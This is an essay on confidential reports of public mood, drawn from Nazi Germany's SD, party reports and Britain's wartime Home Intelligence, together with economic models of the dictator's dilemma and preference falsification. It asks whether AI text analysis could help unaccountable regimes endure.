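# AI surveillance of public mood and the survival of unaccountable power

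## What a mood report is and what rulers wanted from it

A mood report is a regular confidential account of what a population thinks and feels, written for those in power. Both dictatorships and elected governments have commissioned such reports. On 29 November 1943 the SD, the Security Service of the SS, sent one to the Nazi Party Chancellery (SD 1943). It reported that Germans had lost much of their trust in the press and radio and were turning to news from neutral and enemy countries. They resented leading figures who bought up farmland and got themselves private air-raid shelters ("they preach water but drink wine"), and many workers were talking again of classes that exploited them. Only faith in Hitler was "virtually unshaken", and it had recently reached a high point after the freeing of Mussolini and a speech in November.

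The officials who read the finding about Hitler had no easy way to tell whether it was true or just reflected what Germans thought it safe to say in company, or what SD officers thought it safe to write to the party.

Germans also had no lawful means of removing Hitler, whatever they thought of him. Unaccountable power means rule by people whom the governed have no regular, lawful way to remove. Its durability includes both how long a ruler or regime keeps power and how hard it is to dislodge. Some regimes last because attempts to remove them fail, but a regime that is easy to dislodge can also last if nobody tries.

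These old reporting systems matter again because a government that once needed thousands of informants could now use a program to analyze what millions of people write. One fear about AI is that this would help concentrated power last. How seriously to take that fear depends a good deal on what mood reports did for the rulers who had them and on what made the reports wrong.

### Why a feared ruler has to ask

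The dictator's dilemma is that the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn about what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) illustrated it in *The Dictator's Dilemma* with the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities that held music contests began sending him every prize. Their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded wildly, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

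In late 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd from a balcony in Bucharest. Party officials had hastily assembled the crowd, and it jeered him. Four days later he was dead. In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) treat him as a victim of this dilemma and describe the choice such a ruler faces. He can send out the security forces, at a cost, against a threat that may not exist, or he can hold them back and miss a real one. The video of the speech shows that Ceauşescu was shocked, but not whether nobody had told him about the public's mood or he hadn't listened.

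People often hide their opinions from a ruler by misstating them as well as by staying silent. Preference falsification means stating in public a view that differs from the one held in private, because of social or political pressure. Timur Kuran, the economist and political scientist who named it, gave an everyday example in Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), a radio interview. Some friends are deciding how to spend an evening. Each thinks the others want to watch a film, so each agrees to one, and nobody much enjoys it. On the way out, they all tell the host they had a good time. The host now believes they love films and will offer them another one next time.

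Self-censorship is narrower. It means keeping silent about a view for fear of the consequences. When Kuran's economics department was under pressure to hire more women, colleagues who privately worried about limiting the search said nothing in the meeting. A mood report on the department would have omitted their objections, while a report on the film evening would have recorded something false.

Regimes can produce false evidence of public mood on a large scale. Kuran recalls how the Czechoslovak government campaigned against the signatories of Charter 77, a declaration that asked it to respect human rights, and expected citizens to join in. Millions of people, including schoolchildren, wrote to newspapers to condemn the signatories. Anyone who counted those letters might easily have mistaken obedience for support.

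### The reporting chain

There are four steps between a citizen's opinion and a ruler's decision, and each can go wrong in a different way. People express views, someone collects them, officials summarise them and send the summaries to the ruler, and the ruler decides whether to act.

People at the start of the reporting chain keep quiet or pretend. Holquist (1997), in *Information Is the Alpha and Omega of Our Work*, describes how the anti-Bolshevik government of the Don territory sent out secret agents during the Russian Civil War, disguised as actors, refugees and obstetricians. Some of them reported that the population feared to express its views openly. An agent can notice silence and report it, but pretence is harder to detect, although it sometimes leaves traces. Coffey, in *Measuring public opinion under political repression*, points to East German state surveys in which politically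 sensitive questions often drew no refusals. Somebody declines to answer such questions in most surveys, so when nobody does, the most likely explanation is that refusing looked dangerous.

Collection introduces a different fault, because the people heard do not represent the whole population. The SD had around 10,000 agents, who listened on public transport, in shops, at the hairdresser's and among their own families. It drew no samples, as Kirwin (1979) explains in *Nazi Domestic Propaganda and Popular Response, 1943-45*, so its reports could describe a grievance but not show how many Germans shared it. This fault has nothing to do with fear, and Britain's wartime mood reporting had it too. *How the Weekly Report Is Made*, a secret Ministry of Information paper of April 1942, explains that most letters leaving the country went to Ireland, so the question of the Irish ports kept appearing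 in the mail that censors opened long after the average Englishman had lost interest in it. The digital archive A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46 also includes an account from the Nottingham area of local committee members who aired personal grievances and passed them off as the opinion of many.

The officials who then write the summary have careers to protect. On the first day of the war, Hitler made every party official, down to the man in charge of a block, responsible for morale in his area, so an official who reported low morale was reporting his own failure. Kirwin cites two party reports from the Aachen district, for December 1942 and January 1943, that never mentioned Stalingrad, where the Soviets had surrounded a German army. The SD was more candid, but when Kirwin compared its local reports with the national digests, he found less criticism in the digests.

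Nazi officials also softened bad news by distinguishing *Stimmung*, a person's passing mood, from *Haltung*, their underlying bearing. The distinction has some merit, since a man can despair of the war and still turn up at the factory. In practice it became a formula that allowed an official to describe a wretched mood frankly, so long as he added that the bearing remained impeccable.

The last step depends on the ruler, who may not want to know the public's mood. Towards the end of the war Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, came to prefer the fawning reports of his own propaganda offices to the SD's, and put great trust in letters from flatterers. In the summer of 1944 the party forbade its members to cooperate with the SD, and the national reports stopped. A ruler may also listen and be unable to do anything. The SD's paper of November 1943 ended by advising that trust would depend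 on sharing the burdens of war fairly. Following that advice would have meant taking privileges away from the party's own officials, and it could not have undone the loss of the army at Stalingrad.

### Moods and names

A mood report describes people's attitudes in aggregate rather than listing enemies. Holquist calls the gathering of such information surveillance and distinguishes it from policing, which reports on individual malcontents and revolutionaries to protect the existing order. Russian officials had different words for the two and assigned them to different bodies. A government can use a list of enemies to decide whom to arrest, but it may learn from a mood report that the trouble is the price of bread and that arrests won't help.

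In practice one organisation often wanted both. The Cheka, the first Soviet secret police, sent out circulars demanding precise data on organisations "and their individual members" so that it could liquidate the harmful ones. Combining the two jobs has a drawback, because people talk differently if they suspect the listener is taking names. The British ministry saw this and avoided the word "intelligence" where it could. Its regional intelligence officers were called Senior Assistant Officers and assured their contacts that nobody was interested in "snooping".

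Holquist argues that the Soviet and Nazi regimes wanted the aggregate picture in order "to act on people, to change them", not to follow public opinion or even to win support. His best evidence comes from the Don government, which opposed the Bolsheviks. In one region under its control, 97 to 98 per cent of eligible men answered the call-up, a better rate than the tsar had managed in 1914. A tsarist administrator would have been delighted with that turnout, but the reporting official complained that some of the men had come unwillingly.

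This fits Goebbels, who used mood reports to find out which doubts his propaganda had to answer, but it fits less well elsewhere. After the Solidarity revolt of 1980–81, the Polish government set up a polling centre. Coffey relates that politicians expected it to inform them of changes in the social mood and of "possible protests and conflicts", which amounts to early warning. Even in Germany, the aim shrank as the war went badly. Kirwin describes propagandists who had given up deepening anyone's National Socialism and were just trying to hold things together. Early warning helps a regime last more directly than persuasion does, because a regime that learns of trouble early enough can survive without having changed anybody's mind.

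Confidentiality matters to all these uses. The Polish party also publicised a survey of workers in the spring of 1982 that found high satisfaction with the government. A published poll of that kind is meant to persuade, and it can do so without being accurate.

### The British case

Reporting on the public mood is not unique to dictatorships. France, Britain, Germany and Russia all began doing it during the First World War, largely by reading soldiers' letters. One German army censorship board went through more than 54,000 letters in ten days. In the Second World War, the Home Intelligence Division of Britain's Ministry of Information reported daily from May to September 1940 and weekly from October 1940 until the end of 1944, according to A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46's *User Guide*.

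By 1942 each regional officer had between 200 and 400 voluntary contacts, such as doctors, parsons, shopkeepers and trade union officials, who met many people in their work. The officer had to know each contact personally, and recruiting one usually took an interview of at least an hour. Every week he asked some of them how the people they met were reacting to the war and the news, avoiding leading questions and aiming for at least thirty replies. The officers were trained to become "impartial recording and assessing machines". In London three workers drafted the national report and senior staff checked it against the regional ones. The whole job took less than 48 hours.

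The ministry thought the best proof of its accuracy was that thirteen regional reports, compiled without collaboration, usually agreed. But officers with the same training, asking the same kinds of people, would share the same blind spots, so their reports could agree and still be wrong. A separate body, the Wartime Social Survey, asked standard questions of representative samples, though mostly on particular subjects of interest to other departments.

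The British Ministry of Information's *Home Intelligence Weekly Report* (1943) for 23 to 30 November covers almost the same days as the SD's paper. It found the country furious that the government had released Sir Oswald Mosley, the British fascist leader, from detention. The most common complaint, from nine regions, was that there was one law for the rich and another for the poor. Both governments therefore learned in secret that their people suspected the privileged of getting off lightly.

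The difference was that the British public had other ways to respond. Britons were organising petitions, the Trades Union Congress had passed a resolution, and Parliament debated the release on 1 December. People could also object to the reporting itself. When newspapers attacked the ministry's doorstep interviewers in July 1940 as "Cooper's Snoopers", after the minister, Duff Cooper, MPs debated the matter within a week. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, but a parliamentary revolt brought down one prime minister in 1940 and the voters removed the next in 1945. The secret report was therefore only one of a British minister's several sources on public opinion, whereas rulers who have shut down the other sources depend on it much more.

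### What software can do with opinion

Much of the work in the middle of the reporting chain is reading and summarising. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, can do both, and can also classify and write text. Two kinds of classification matter most for mood reports. Sentiment analysis automatically sorts texts by the feeling they express, and stance detection judges whether a text supports or opposes a given person, policy or idea. The two can give opposite results for the same sentence. Suppose a Londoner in 1943 had written that the mob baying for Mosley's re-arrest made him sick. The sentiment is negative, but the stance is in favour of Mosley's release. A program that counted angry words would have wrongly classed the writer as a critic of the government.

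Both techniques are older than LLMs, but a single LLM system can classify a million messages and then draft the report. It starts from what people have chosen to write, so the text already reflects whatever they hid or faked. Software also makes it easier to link moods to names. A British contact passed on what "people" were saying, whereas an online post usually comes with an account attached, so the program that counts critics can also list them.

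### Accuracy and usefulness

A mood report can be accurate without helping to keep the ruler in power. The SD could describe the country's loss of trust quite accurately without giving the Nazi leadership any way to reverse it. An inaccurate report can also be useful, since one that exaggerates anger over bread may still get the bread delivered in time.

They also call for different evidence. Testing accuracy requires another measure of what people thought, and good ones are rare. Kirwin was struck by how often American analysts, who inferred German morale from German propaganda, reached the same conclusions as the German mood reports. But Goebbels shaped that propaganda partly in response to the mood reports, so the analysts' evidence was not fully independent of them. Testing usefulness requires comparing how long rulers lasted with better and worse information, and ruling out that the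 better-informed ones were simply stronger to begin with. Martin Dimitrov, who studied communist Bulgaria and China in *Dictatorship and Information*, argues that rulers can solve the dictator's dilemma and that abundant information prolongs their regimes, though it cannot make them last indefinitely.

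## What theory says knowledge of the public mood is worth

If information prolongs regimes, as Dimitrov argues, it must do so by letting rulers make better decisions than they would without it. Economists and sociologists have built simple models of those decisions. The models show what would have to be true for a ruler to gain anything from reports on the public mood, but they can't show how much any real ruler gained. They also differ on whether a ruler can ever learn when people will act, which is what he most needs to know.

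### What fear does to a ruler's information

Wintrobe argues that a ruler can't escape the dictator's dilemma by paying people, because he still can't tell whether their devotion is genuine. Wintrobe concludes, in a passage that Gehlbach and colleagues quote, that the greater the dictator's power, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid".

In a summary of his theory, Wintrobe (2001) argues that the ruler's insecurity makes repression insufficient by itself, so he also has to buy loyalty. According to the Independent Institute's review of Wintrobe's book, most of the ruler's opponents pose as supporters. He will therefore pay some people who would have been loyal for nothing and others who will desert him anyway. An accurate report on the public mood could save him money even if nobody was planning a revolt.

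Wintrobe's conclusion doesn't quite follow from his premise, though. Gehlbach and colleagues accept that repression spoils a ruler's information but point out that it also makes force cheaper to use, because the security forces are already on the payroll. In their model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition can see which, but both see a public display, such as a rally. A popular ruler always draws a friendly crowd, and an unpopular one sometimes does too, more often as repression increases. A ruler loses power only if he is unpopular, the opposition challenges him and he has not called out his forces.

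In an invented example, there is a 40 per cent chance that the ruler is popular, and the opposition will challenge him only if it thinks he is probably unpopular. A popular ruler always draws a friendly crowd. If an unpopular ruler draws a friendly crowd half the time, seeing one raises the chance that he is popular to 57 per cent, so the opposition stays at home and he is safe. In a more repressive country, where an unpopular ruler draws a friendly crowd nine times in ten, the same crowd raises the chance only to 43 per cent. The opposition will then challenge him, and he must either pay for the security forces or accept a 57 per cent risk of losing power.

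In the most repressive states, using force does the ruler so little harm that he uses it on suspicion alone and survives. The rulers in danger are moderately repressive and were probably unpopular to begin with. They have frightened people enough to make evidence of the public mood unreliable, but using troops at every suspicion of unrest would still do them too much harm. A harsh regime can therefore last for decades knowing almost nothing about what people think, so its survival doesn't show that its mood reports were reliable.

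The friendly crowd fails to protect the ruler in the harsher country because his opponents don't believe it either. Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that the dictator's dilemma is largely a problem of what the opposition believes. A secret report does nothing about that, since the opposition never reads it. (Their basic model also gives both sides the same information, so it can't put a price on a report that only the ruler sees.)

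A partly rigged election can change what the opposition believes. With the numbers above, the ruler can arrange to win every time he is popular and 74 per cent of the time when he isn't. A victory will still be just convincing enough to keep the opposition at home, and his chance of surviving without calling out his forces rises from 43 to 85 per cent. But he can still lose. Augusto Pinochet in Chile and Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland both had to step down after votes that went against them.

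### Why rulers with good sources were surprised

Some rulers had plenty of sources and still didn't foresee their fall. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) gives examples from three revolutions. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, the CIA judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah, privately told associates that the Shah would put it down. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the Tsarina dismissed the strikes in the capital as "a hooligan movement" and thought everyone would probably have stayed at home if the weather had been very cold. Louis XVI of France believed that the middle class, which was about to lead the revolution against him, was his strongest support.

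Kuran's explanation is preference falsification. In his account, someone who dislikes the government can support it in public or side with the opposition. He weighs the rewards and punishments he expects from others, which depend on how many people are already on each side, against the discomfort of denying what he believes. He ignores his own effect on the outcome because one person's choice hardly matters. So he stays outwardly loyal until he expects the opposition to be large enough, and people who hate the government more will switch sooner.

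Mood reports could therefore show private anger growing for years without a single person opposing the government publicly, because nobody wants to go first. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, is as hostile to the government as possible, yet nobody opposes it publicly. In his model, discontent can prepare a revolution, but something else has to change to start one, such as the punishment for dissent or people's estimate of how many others would join.

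Kuran defined a quiet country's revolutionary potential as the share of people who would change sides in a revolution, minus the share who must be expected to change sides before the rest follow. In one hypothetical country, people must expect half the population to join before a revolt can grow, and it then grows to 80 per cent, so the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In another, an expected 20 per cent is enough and the revolt then takes in everybody, so the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The second country is far more dangerous to its ruler, but neither has any public opponents today, so a report based on what people say in public would be identical for both.

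A secret service that learned people's private views would do better than that, but how much better is unclear. In February 1917, the regiments that normally guarded the Tsar in Petrograd, the Russian capital, were away at the front, and most of their replacements were raw recruits who shared the mood of the civilians around them. A good mood report could have included this. But it could hardly have predicted that, on the same day, a rumour of food shortages would fill the streets with queues, a large industrial complex would lock out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers would go looking for distraction, and women would leave their factories early to march for Women's Day.

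In a later article, *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran generalized from the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, predicting that revolutions will inevitably go on surprising the world. His cases support this less firmly than they seem to, because he chose revolutions that had surprised people, and a ruler who foresaw a revolution and prevented it would have left none to study. The cases show that good access to information can fail to give warning, but not how often it succeeds.

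### Ten people in a square

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, had already shown that the average mood may reveal little. A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before he will join. If ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the one with threshold 0 starts alone. The one with threshold 1 then joins him, followed by the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are protesting.

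If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still goes out but remains alone, because everyone else is waiting to see at least two protesters. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. Granovetter, whose example used a crowd of 100, remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one demented troublemaker.

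To tell these two groups apart, a secret policeman would need to know almost exactly how many others had to act before each person would. Most people have probably never asked themselves what their own number is. The groups would look the same in even a perfectly accurate report of how angry people were.

The example makes prediction look harder than it is, because everyone in it follows their threshold exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who sometimes join too early or hang back too long. They drew crowds of 100 at random from a population whose average threshold was 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, nearly the whole crowd joined the protest about a quarter of the time and the protest failed otherwise, although the crowds had almost the same average threshold. When people departed from their thresholds about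 3 per cent of the time, the protest spread to everybody within 25 rounds.

This is because a gap in the thresholds no longer stops the process for good. Sooner or later somebody joins "by mistake", which is enough to bring in the next person, and big crowds have more such people. Crowds of 1,000 reached full participation within ten rounds, while groups of ten stayed very hard to predict. So the average mood of a large population may be well worth knowing after all.

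This reassurance has limits. Macy and Evtushenko also found that where people had less interest in protesting, the same small errors sometimes set off protests that strict thresholds would have ruled out, and these outcomes became harder to predict. Their simulated people can also see how many others have joined, which a censor would try to prevent, and can go home if they joined too soon. Under a harsh dictatorship, someone who joins too soon may go to prison, so that error should be rarer there. A ruler might reasonably expect to learn from a mood report that a region is dangerous, but not on which day protests will start.

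### What a warning is worth

Knowing that a region is dangerous is useful to a ruler only if it changes what he does. Suppose the chance of a revolt is 0.2, the ruler would lose 100 if it happened, and he could prevent it by giving up 30 in a concession. The units don't matter, and he could equally deploy police instead of making a concession.

Without a report, the ruler can always concede and lose 30, or never concede and lose 100 a fifth of the time, for an average loss of 20. Never conceding is the better choice. With a perfect report, he concedes only when a revolt is coming, so his expected loss falls to 0.2 × 30 = 6. The report is therefore worth 20 − 6 = 14 to him.

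Now suppose the report is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not a revolt is coming. The probability of a correct warning is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Half of the warnings are false, but it still makes sense for the ruler to act on them, because conceding means a loss of 30 and ignoring a warning means an expected loss of 50. He concedes 32 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 9.6, and misses a revolt 4 per cent of the time, which adds 4. His total expected loss is 13.6, so this report is worth 6.4, less than half as much as the perfect one.

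| How often the report is right, in either case | Expected loss | Worth of the report |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 20 | – |
| 60% | 20 | 0 |
| 70% | 17.4 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 100% | 6 | 14 |

A report that is right 60 per cent of the time is more accurate than a coin toss but still worth nothing to the ruler. Revolts are uncommon, so most of its warnings are false. The chance of revolt after a warning is only 27 per cent, so the ruler should ignore it. With these numbers, a report has to be right about 63 per cent of the time before it has any value, and each further percentage point of accuracy adds the same amount.

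The direction of the errors matters too. Wintrobe's argument suggests that reports will be too optimistic, often missing real discontent but never reporting discontent that doesn't exist. Suppose a report misses half of all coming revolts and never raises a false alarm. The ruler's expected loss is then 13, slightly better than with the report that was right 80 per cent of the time in either case. He can believe every warning he gets, so he never wastes a concession. A flattering reporting chain may be worth keeping as long as some bad news gets through, but it is dangerous if the ruler takes the absence of warnings as proof that all is well.

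All of this assumes that the concession works. If nothing he can offer or threaten will stop the revolt, even a perfect report is worth nothing to his hold on power, because it can't improve his decision. Bulgaria's communists may have been close to this position in 1989. If the concession works only half the time, the perfect report is worth 4 instead of 14, and if it works 30 per cent of the time or less, the report is worth nothing.

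Kuran gives several reasons why late concessions fail. As the demonstrations grew in 1978, the Shah abolished the Women's Ministry and jailed some of his former ministers. But he couldn't meet every demand in so short a time, and nobody would have believed a sudden promise to govern by Khomeini's principles. His family, generals and ministers would also have needed time to agree on a new course. And he probably would not have conceded some things even to save his throne.

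A concession can also make matters worse. The Shah had earlier allowed the press more freedom and opened some military trials to the public, partly to forestall pressure from President Carter over human rights. Kuran thinks these measures helped the opposition grow by letting people discover how many others were angry. He quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century historian of the French Revolution, who thought the most dangerous moment for a bad government was usually when it began to reform.

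An early report of the public mood is worth more to a ruler than a late one of equal accuracy. When few people have shown their anger, he can lower a price or dismiss a governor without seeming to give in. Once crowds are protesting in the streets, he may know exactly what people want but have nothing left to offer that they would accept.

### Channels that inform both sides

A ruler could learn a good deal by letting people speak freely, but then they would also hear each other. *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2007) models this trade-off. The ruler in the model needs to know whether his officials are doing their jobs. That is different from knowing the public mood, though people's complaints are often about how officials do their jobs.

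The ruler can learn whether a policy has failed from a secret service or from free media. The secret service reports only to him, but an official who has failed can bribe it to keep quiet, and preventing this costs money. Many competing newspapers can't easily agree to hide a failure. But they publish it, so everybody learns that the policy failed and that everybody else knows it too. In the model, citizens who were each privately unhappy can then act together, and they replace the ruler.

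Rulers face risks whether they restrict information or allow freer speech. Egorov and colleagues cite China's response to SARS as an example of the first risk. Local authorities first heard of the respiratory disease in November 2002, but the government took no real action until late March 2003, and Beijing hospitals hid or moved patients when international inspectors visited. Mikhail Gorbachev faced the opposite risk in the Soviet Union. He could hardly reform an inefficient bureaucracy without freer speech, but freer speech threatened the party's rule.

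As a compromise, some dictators set up several security services to spy on each other and on everyone else. The paper's examples include Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Mobutu in Zaire. Rival services find it harder to collude with officials, but more people know the secrets, and the arrangement is slow and expensive.

The model also predicts which rulers will choose secrecy. A ruler who depends on oil income has more to lose from being overthrown and less need for competent officials, so he should allow less press freedom. Egorov and colleagues found that the media were less free in oil-rich countries, especially the less democratic ones, even when they compared the same country over time. They found no such relationship in mature democracies. Another possible explanation is that oil money lets rulers buy off people who object to censorship. Egorov and colleagues tried to account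 for this by controlling for national income and the size of government, so the result supports their theory but doesn't rule out every version of that explanation.

Rulers can also learn about the public mood from protests. In *Regularizing Rioting* (2013), Peter Lorentzen, a political scientist who works on China, modelled why an authoritarian government might tolerate small protests over narrow economic grievances. Protesting takes more time and carries more risk than grumbling, so the groups that do it are likely to have serious complaints. The government can then buy those groups off and spend nothing on the rest. This works only while the protests stay separate. If many groups are close to revolt, they also learn from each tolerated protest that other groups are discontented. In Lorentzen's related 2014 model of censorship, the government lets journalists expose local officials but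 restricts them more tightly as social tension rises.

Whether citizens' knowledge of each other's views endangers a ruler depends on how much they know. In *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information*, Barbera and Jackson (2016) found that a population may revolt if its members know very little about each other, or if they know a great deal, but that knowing the views of just a few others can make a revolt impossible. A potential rebel who meets two contented neighbours, for example, may give up. In a later draft, Barbera and Jackson (2019) add that people mostly meet others like themselves, so they learn less from these conversations than they might think. The two economists regard mass protest as an important step towards a revolution because it requires some sacrifice from those who take part, which makes it more informative.

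The earlier arithmetic suggests that a ruler can tolerate an open channel that helps citizens coordinate, provided he can read it accurately and respond to what he reads. Suppose the channel gives him a perfect report but raises the chance of revolt from the original 20 per cent. He still gains from it until that chance passes about 67 per cent, because he can buy off every revolt for 30. If the channel is right only 80 per cent of the time, he starts to lose once the chance passes 37 per cent.

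Secrecy avoids the problem, which may be why every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances", according to a note in *Now out of Never*. But secrecy also means that nobody outside can correct the report.

### What the evidence can test

Wintrobe's argument implies that fear makes reports on the public mood understate discontent. Historians can test this where another record of opinion survives, by checking whether reports from the places and periods of greatest fear understated discontent more often than they overstated it. Evidence that secret police exaggerated threats to protect their budgets would count against his argument.

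If the value of a report lies in the decisions it changes, archives should contain orders that followed from reports, such as a delivery of meat or the withdrawal of a price rise. Good information should also help rulers more when they can quickly send money, goods or police, so a bankrupt government should benefit less than a solvent one with equally accurate reports.

If Kuran's theory is right, a regime's reports should identify people's grievances but misjudge when the regime will fall. A regime that collapsed despite having accurate reports fits this theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the ruler saw the end coming and had no remedy. The last reports before the fall can help show which explanation is correct. If they described anger over shortages but assumed that the regime would survive, its officials had failed to foresee the collapse. If they warned of collapse and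 the leaders could find nothing to do about it, better forecasting would not have saved them.

The models of media and protest predict that rulers will prefer channels that citizens can't see, tolerate open complaint mainly when it is local and about lower officials, and close it off as tension rises. By the same reasoning, a ruler who opened the press during a crisis to find out what people thought would be taking an unwise risk.

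## Archives of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union

Historians can try some of these tests on Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, because the Allies captured the Nazi regime's secret files at the end of the war and researchers gained access to much of the secret Soviet material in the 1990s. Germany is the easier case, since rival organisations there reported on the same people at the same time, and each had its own reasons to slant its reports.

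### How the SD made its national reports

The SD began as an intelligence service that hunted the regime's opponents. In the mid-1930s its chief, Reinhard Heydrich, decided that the remaining opponents had hidden within ordinary German life, so the SD would have to watch all of it. Schreiber (2008), in *Die „Wandlungen unseres Kampfes“*, traces the SD's network of informants to this argument. From 1939 an office in Berlin under the economist Otto Ohlendorf did this work, covering law, ethnic policy, culture and the economy.

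A surviving card index lists 2,746 informants in Saxony alone. Medienservice Sachsen (2012), the state government's press service, remarks on how willingly people from business, science, culture and public administration signed up. The Saxon count is surprisingly large compared with Kirwin's figure of about 10,000 agents for the whole country, since only about one German in fifteen lived in Saxony. The index may include people who served at different times, or the national figure may be too low. With so many professionals among them, the informants probably heard more from managers and civil servants than from farmhands.

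Some informants had a reason to report grievances honestly. Paul Pechfelder of Leipzig agreed in 1943 to write short reports on the public mood and on supplies. In May 1945 he said he had hoped to correct injustices that he felt himself. After the defeat he had good reason to present his motives favorably, but if he did want the authorities to improve supplies, he was unlikely to tell them that all was well.

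In Dresden, SD staff wrote up every Friday what people were saying around their homes and workplaces, noted any rumours and tried to record the opinions of different social groups separately. City offices such as Leipzig's sent their reports to a regional office, which reported to Berlin. There Ohlendorf's staff sorted the material under up to six headings, from the general mood to public health, for the leaders of the SS, the state and the party. De Gruyter Brill's *Stimmungs- und Lageberichte* (2023), a database of the reports, dates the start of regular reporting to 1938 and the title *Meldungen aus dem Reich* ("Reports from the Reich") to December 1939. The reports came out three times a week at first, and twice a week from mid-May 1940.

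Berlin also sent questions to the regional offices. On 4 February 1943, two days after the fighting at Stalingrad ended, Ohlendorf's office told all of them that the newspapers would treat the defeat as heroic and print no black borders, and asked how readers took this. The Leipzig office gave the propagandists blunt advice that winter. One paper had boasted that the loss of twenty aircraft was a heavy setback for the enemy's air force. Readers called this cheap consolation because they assumed that 150 to 200 bombers had come.

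The SD took rumours just as seriously. In 1941 Ohlendorf's office ordered its staff to trace them from person to person, and said that four or five interviews usually led to a source. It wanted to learn how rumours spread so that the party could counter them, but an investigator who followed these instructions also collected a list of names.

The SD had orders to describe the mood "as it was, not as it could or ought to be", a phrase Kirwin quotes. A later order undercut this by formalizing the distinction between people's passing mood and their underlying bearing. Martin Bormann, who ran the Party Chancellery, had declared their bearing towards Hitler and the war impeccable, and by January 1943 SD offices were telling their branches to assume this until someone proved otherwise. Schreiber thinks the rule let the SD keep reporting frankly by protecting its men from charges of defeatism.

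It also weakened the SD's most important finding. In February 1943 the Leipzig office reported that educated people's trust in Hitler was badly shaken or gone because they blamed him for sacrificing an army out of stubbornness. In November, Ohlendorf's office conceded in the SD's *Basic Questions Regarding the Mood and Attitude of the German People* (1943) that Stalingrad had strained faith in Hitler, but called that faith virtually unshaken. Trust may have recovered in between, and Leipzig's educated classes were a small minority. But SD staff had instructions to presume loyalty to Hitler. Their findings that people distrusted the newspapers and resented private air-raid shelters are more credible, because nobody had instructed them to find either.

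### The party's rival reports

Unger (1965), in *The public opinion reports of the nazi party*, compared the party's own mood reports with those of the security agencies. Höök (1966), in *Opinionsrapportering inom det nazistiska partiet*, summarised the comparison in detail for the Swedish government's board for psychological defence. Local party leaders reported to their district, the districts reported to the region once a month, and the region reported to the Party Chancellery every week, usually by teleprinter. (Kirwin gives a different timetable, with districts reporting fortnightly and regions monthly.)

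Some of the distortion came from bad clerical work. Regional leaders spread the districts' deadlines over the month, so each weekly report drew on only about a quarter of the districts. They often copied a few passages from a district's report into their own without mentioning that the passages concerned a single district. A region's mood could therefore seem to the Chancellery to change from one week to the next simply because the reports it received covered different districts.

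Local Nazi party officials wore a uniform or an armband, and people rarely voiced doubts about the regime in front of them. Better clerks could not have fixed this. Officials were also held responsible for the morale they reported on. The Chancellery kept demanding complete truthfulness while warning them not to mistake isolated pessimistic talk among the lower classes for the general opinion. The easiest way to obey both instructions was to leave the pessimists out. Other bodies, such as the propaganda ministry, had their own reporters in each region, but these reporters were subordinate to the regional party leader, who received copies of their reports.

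Party officials wrote that spirits were good, whereas SD men tried to support their statements with interviews and direct quotations. SD men also regularly passed on jokes about the leaders, which party officials hardly ever did. The party's reports describe unwavering faith in Hitler and his policies, but according to Höök, the SD followed the ups and downs of opinion in a broadly credible way.

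The SD had its own bias, though. Its superiors judged agents and local offices by how many hostile remarks and acts they uncovered, and the service's standing depended on the regime's belief that it needed such a service. Schreiber adds that headquarters rated staff by their skill at detecting hidden links between enemies. In 1941 an SD man in Vienna alleged a Jewish conspiracy behind an operetta called *Ist Valentin verrückt?* ("Is Valentin Mad?"). His evidence was that its director and its lyricist had Jewish wives, and that a Jewish music publisher who had paid for the music years before had just returned from Dachau.

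Wintrobe argues that fear makes reports understate discontent. This holds for the party but only partly for the SD. Both services depended on frightened people, but SD men could gain from reporting discontent, while party men could only lose by it. In a top-secret report of August 1935, printed in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The SS (Schutzstaffel)*, an official in Hanover complained that people hid their opinions so carefully that he found it increasingly hard to assess them. He was still sure that unease had spread much further than party offices admitted.

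The exiled Social Democrats collected mood reports through their own contacts in Germany, which provide an outside check from the same year. Some of these reports appear in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nazi Party*. In November 1935 the Social Democrats found that grumbling had spread since the year before, but that the grumblers had no will to overturn the system and no idea what should replace it. This finding is easier to believe because the Social Democrats would have much preferred to find a country close to revolt. It is also consistent with the Hanover official's finding, since unease can be widespread without anyone planning to act on it.

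### Who objected to the SD's reports

Goebbels was at first pleased with the SD's reports. In January 1943 he noted in his diary that, according to the SD, the people wanted total war as quickly as possible because they found the measures so far too feeble. Schreiber observes that he took from the reports whatever suited his beliefs. The SD made this easy by reporting his own propaganda back to him as public opinion. On 2 February, for example, the Leipzig office reported that a speech he had given three days earlier had lifted the workers' mood. It also joined in his attacks on the idle rich, quoting an informant who looked forward to the disappearance of fashionable ladies with red fingernails.

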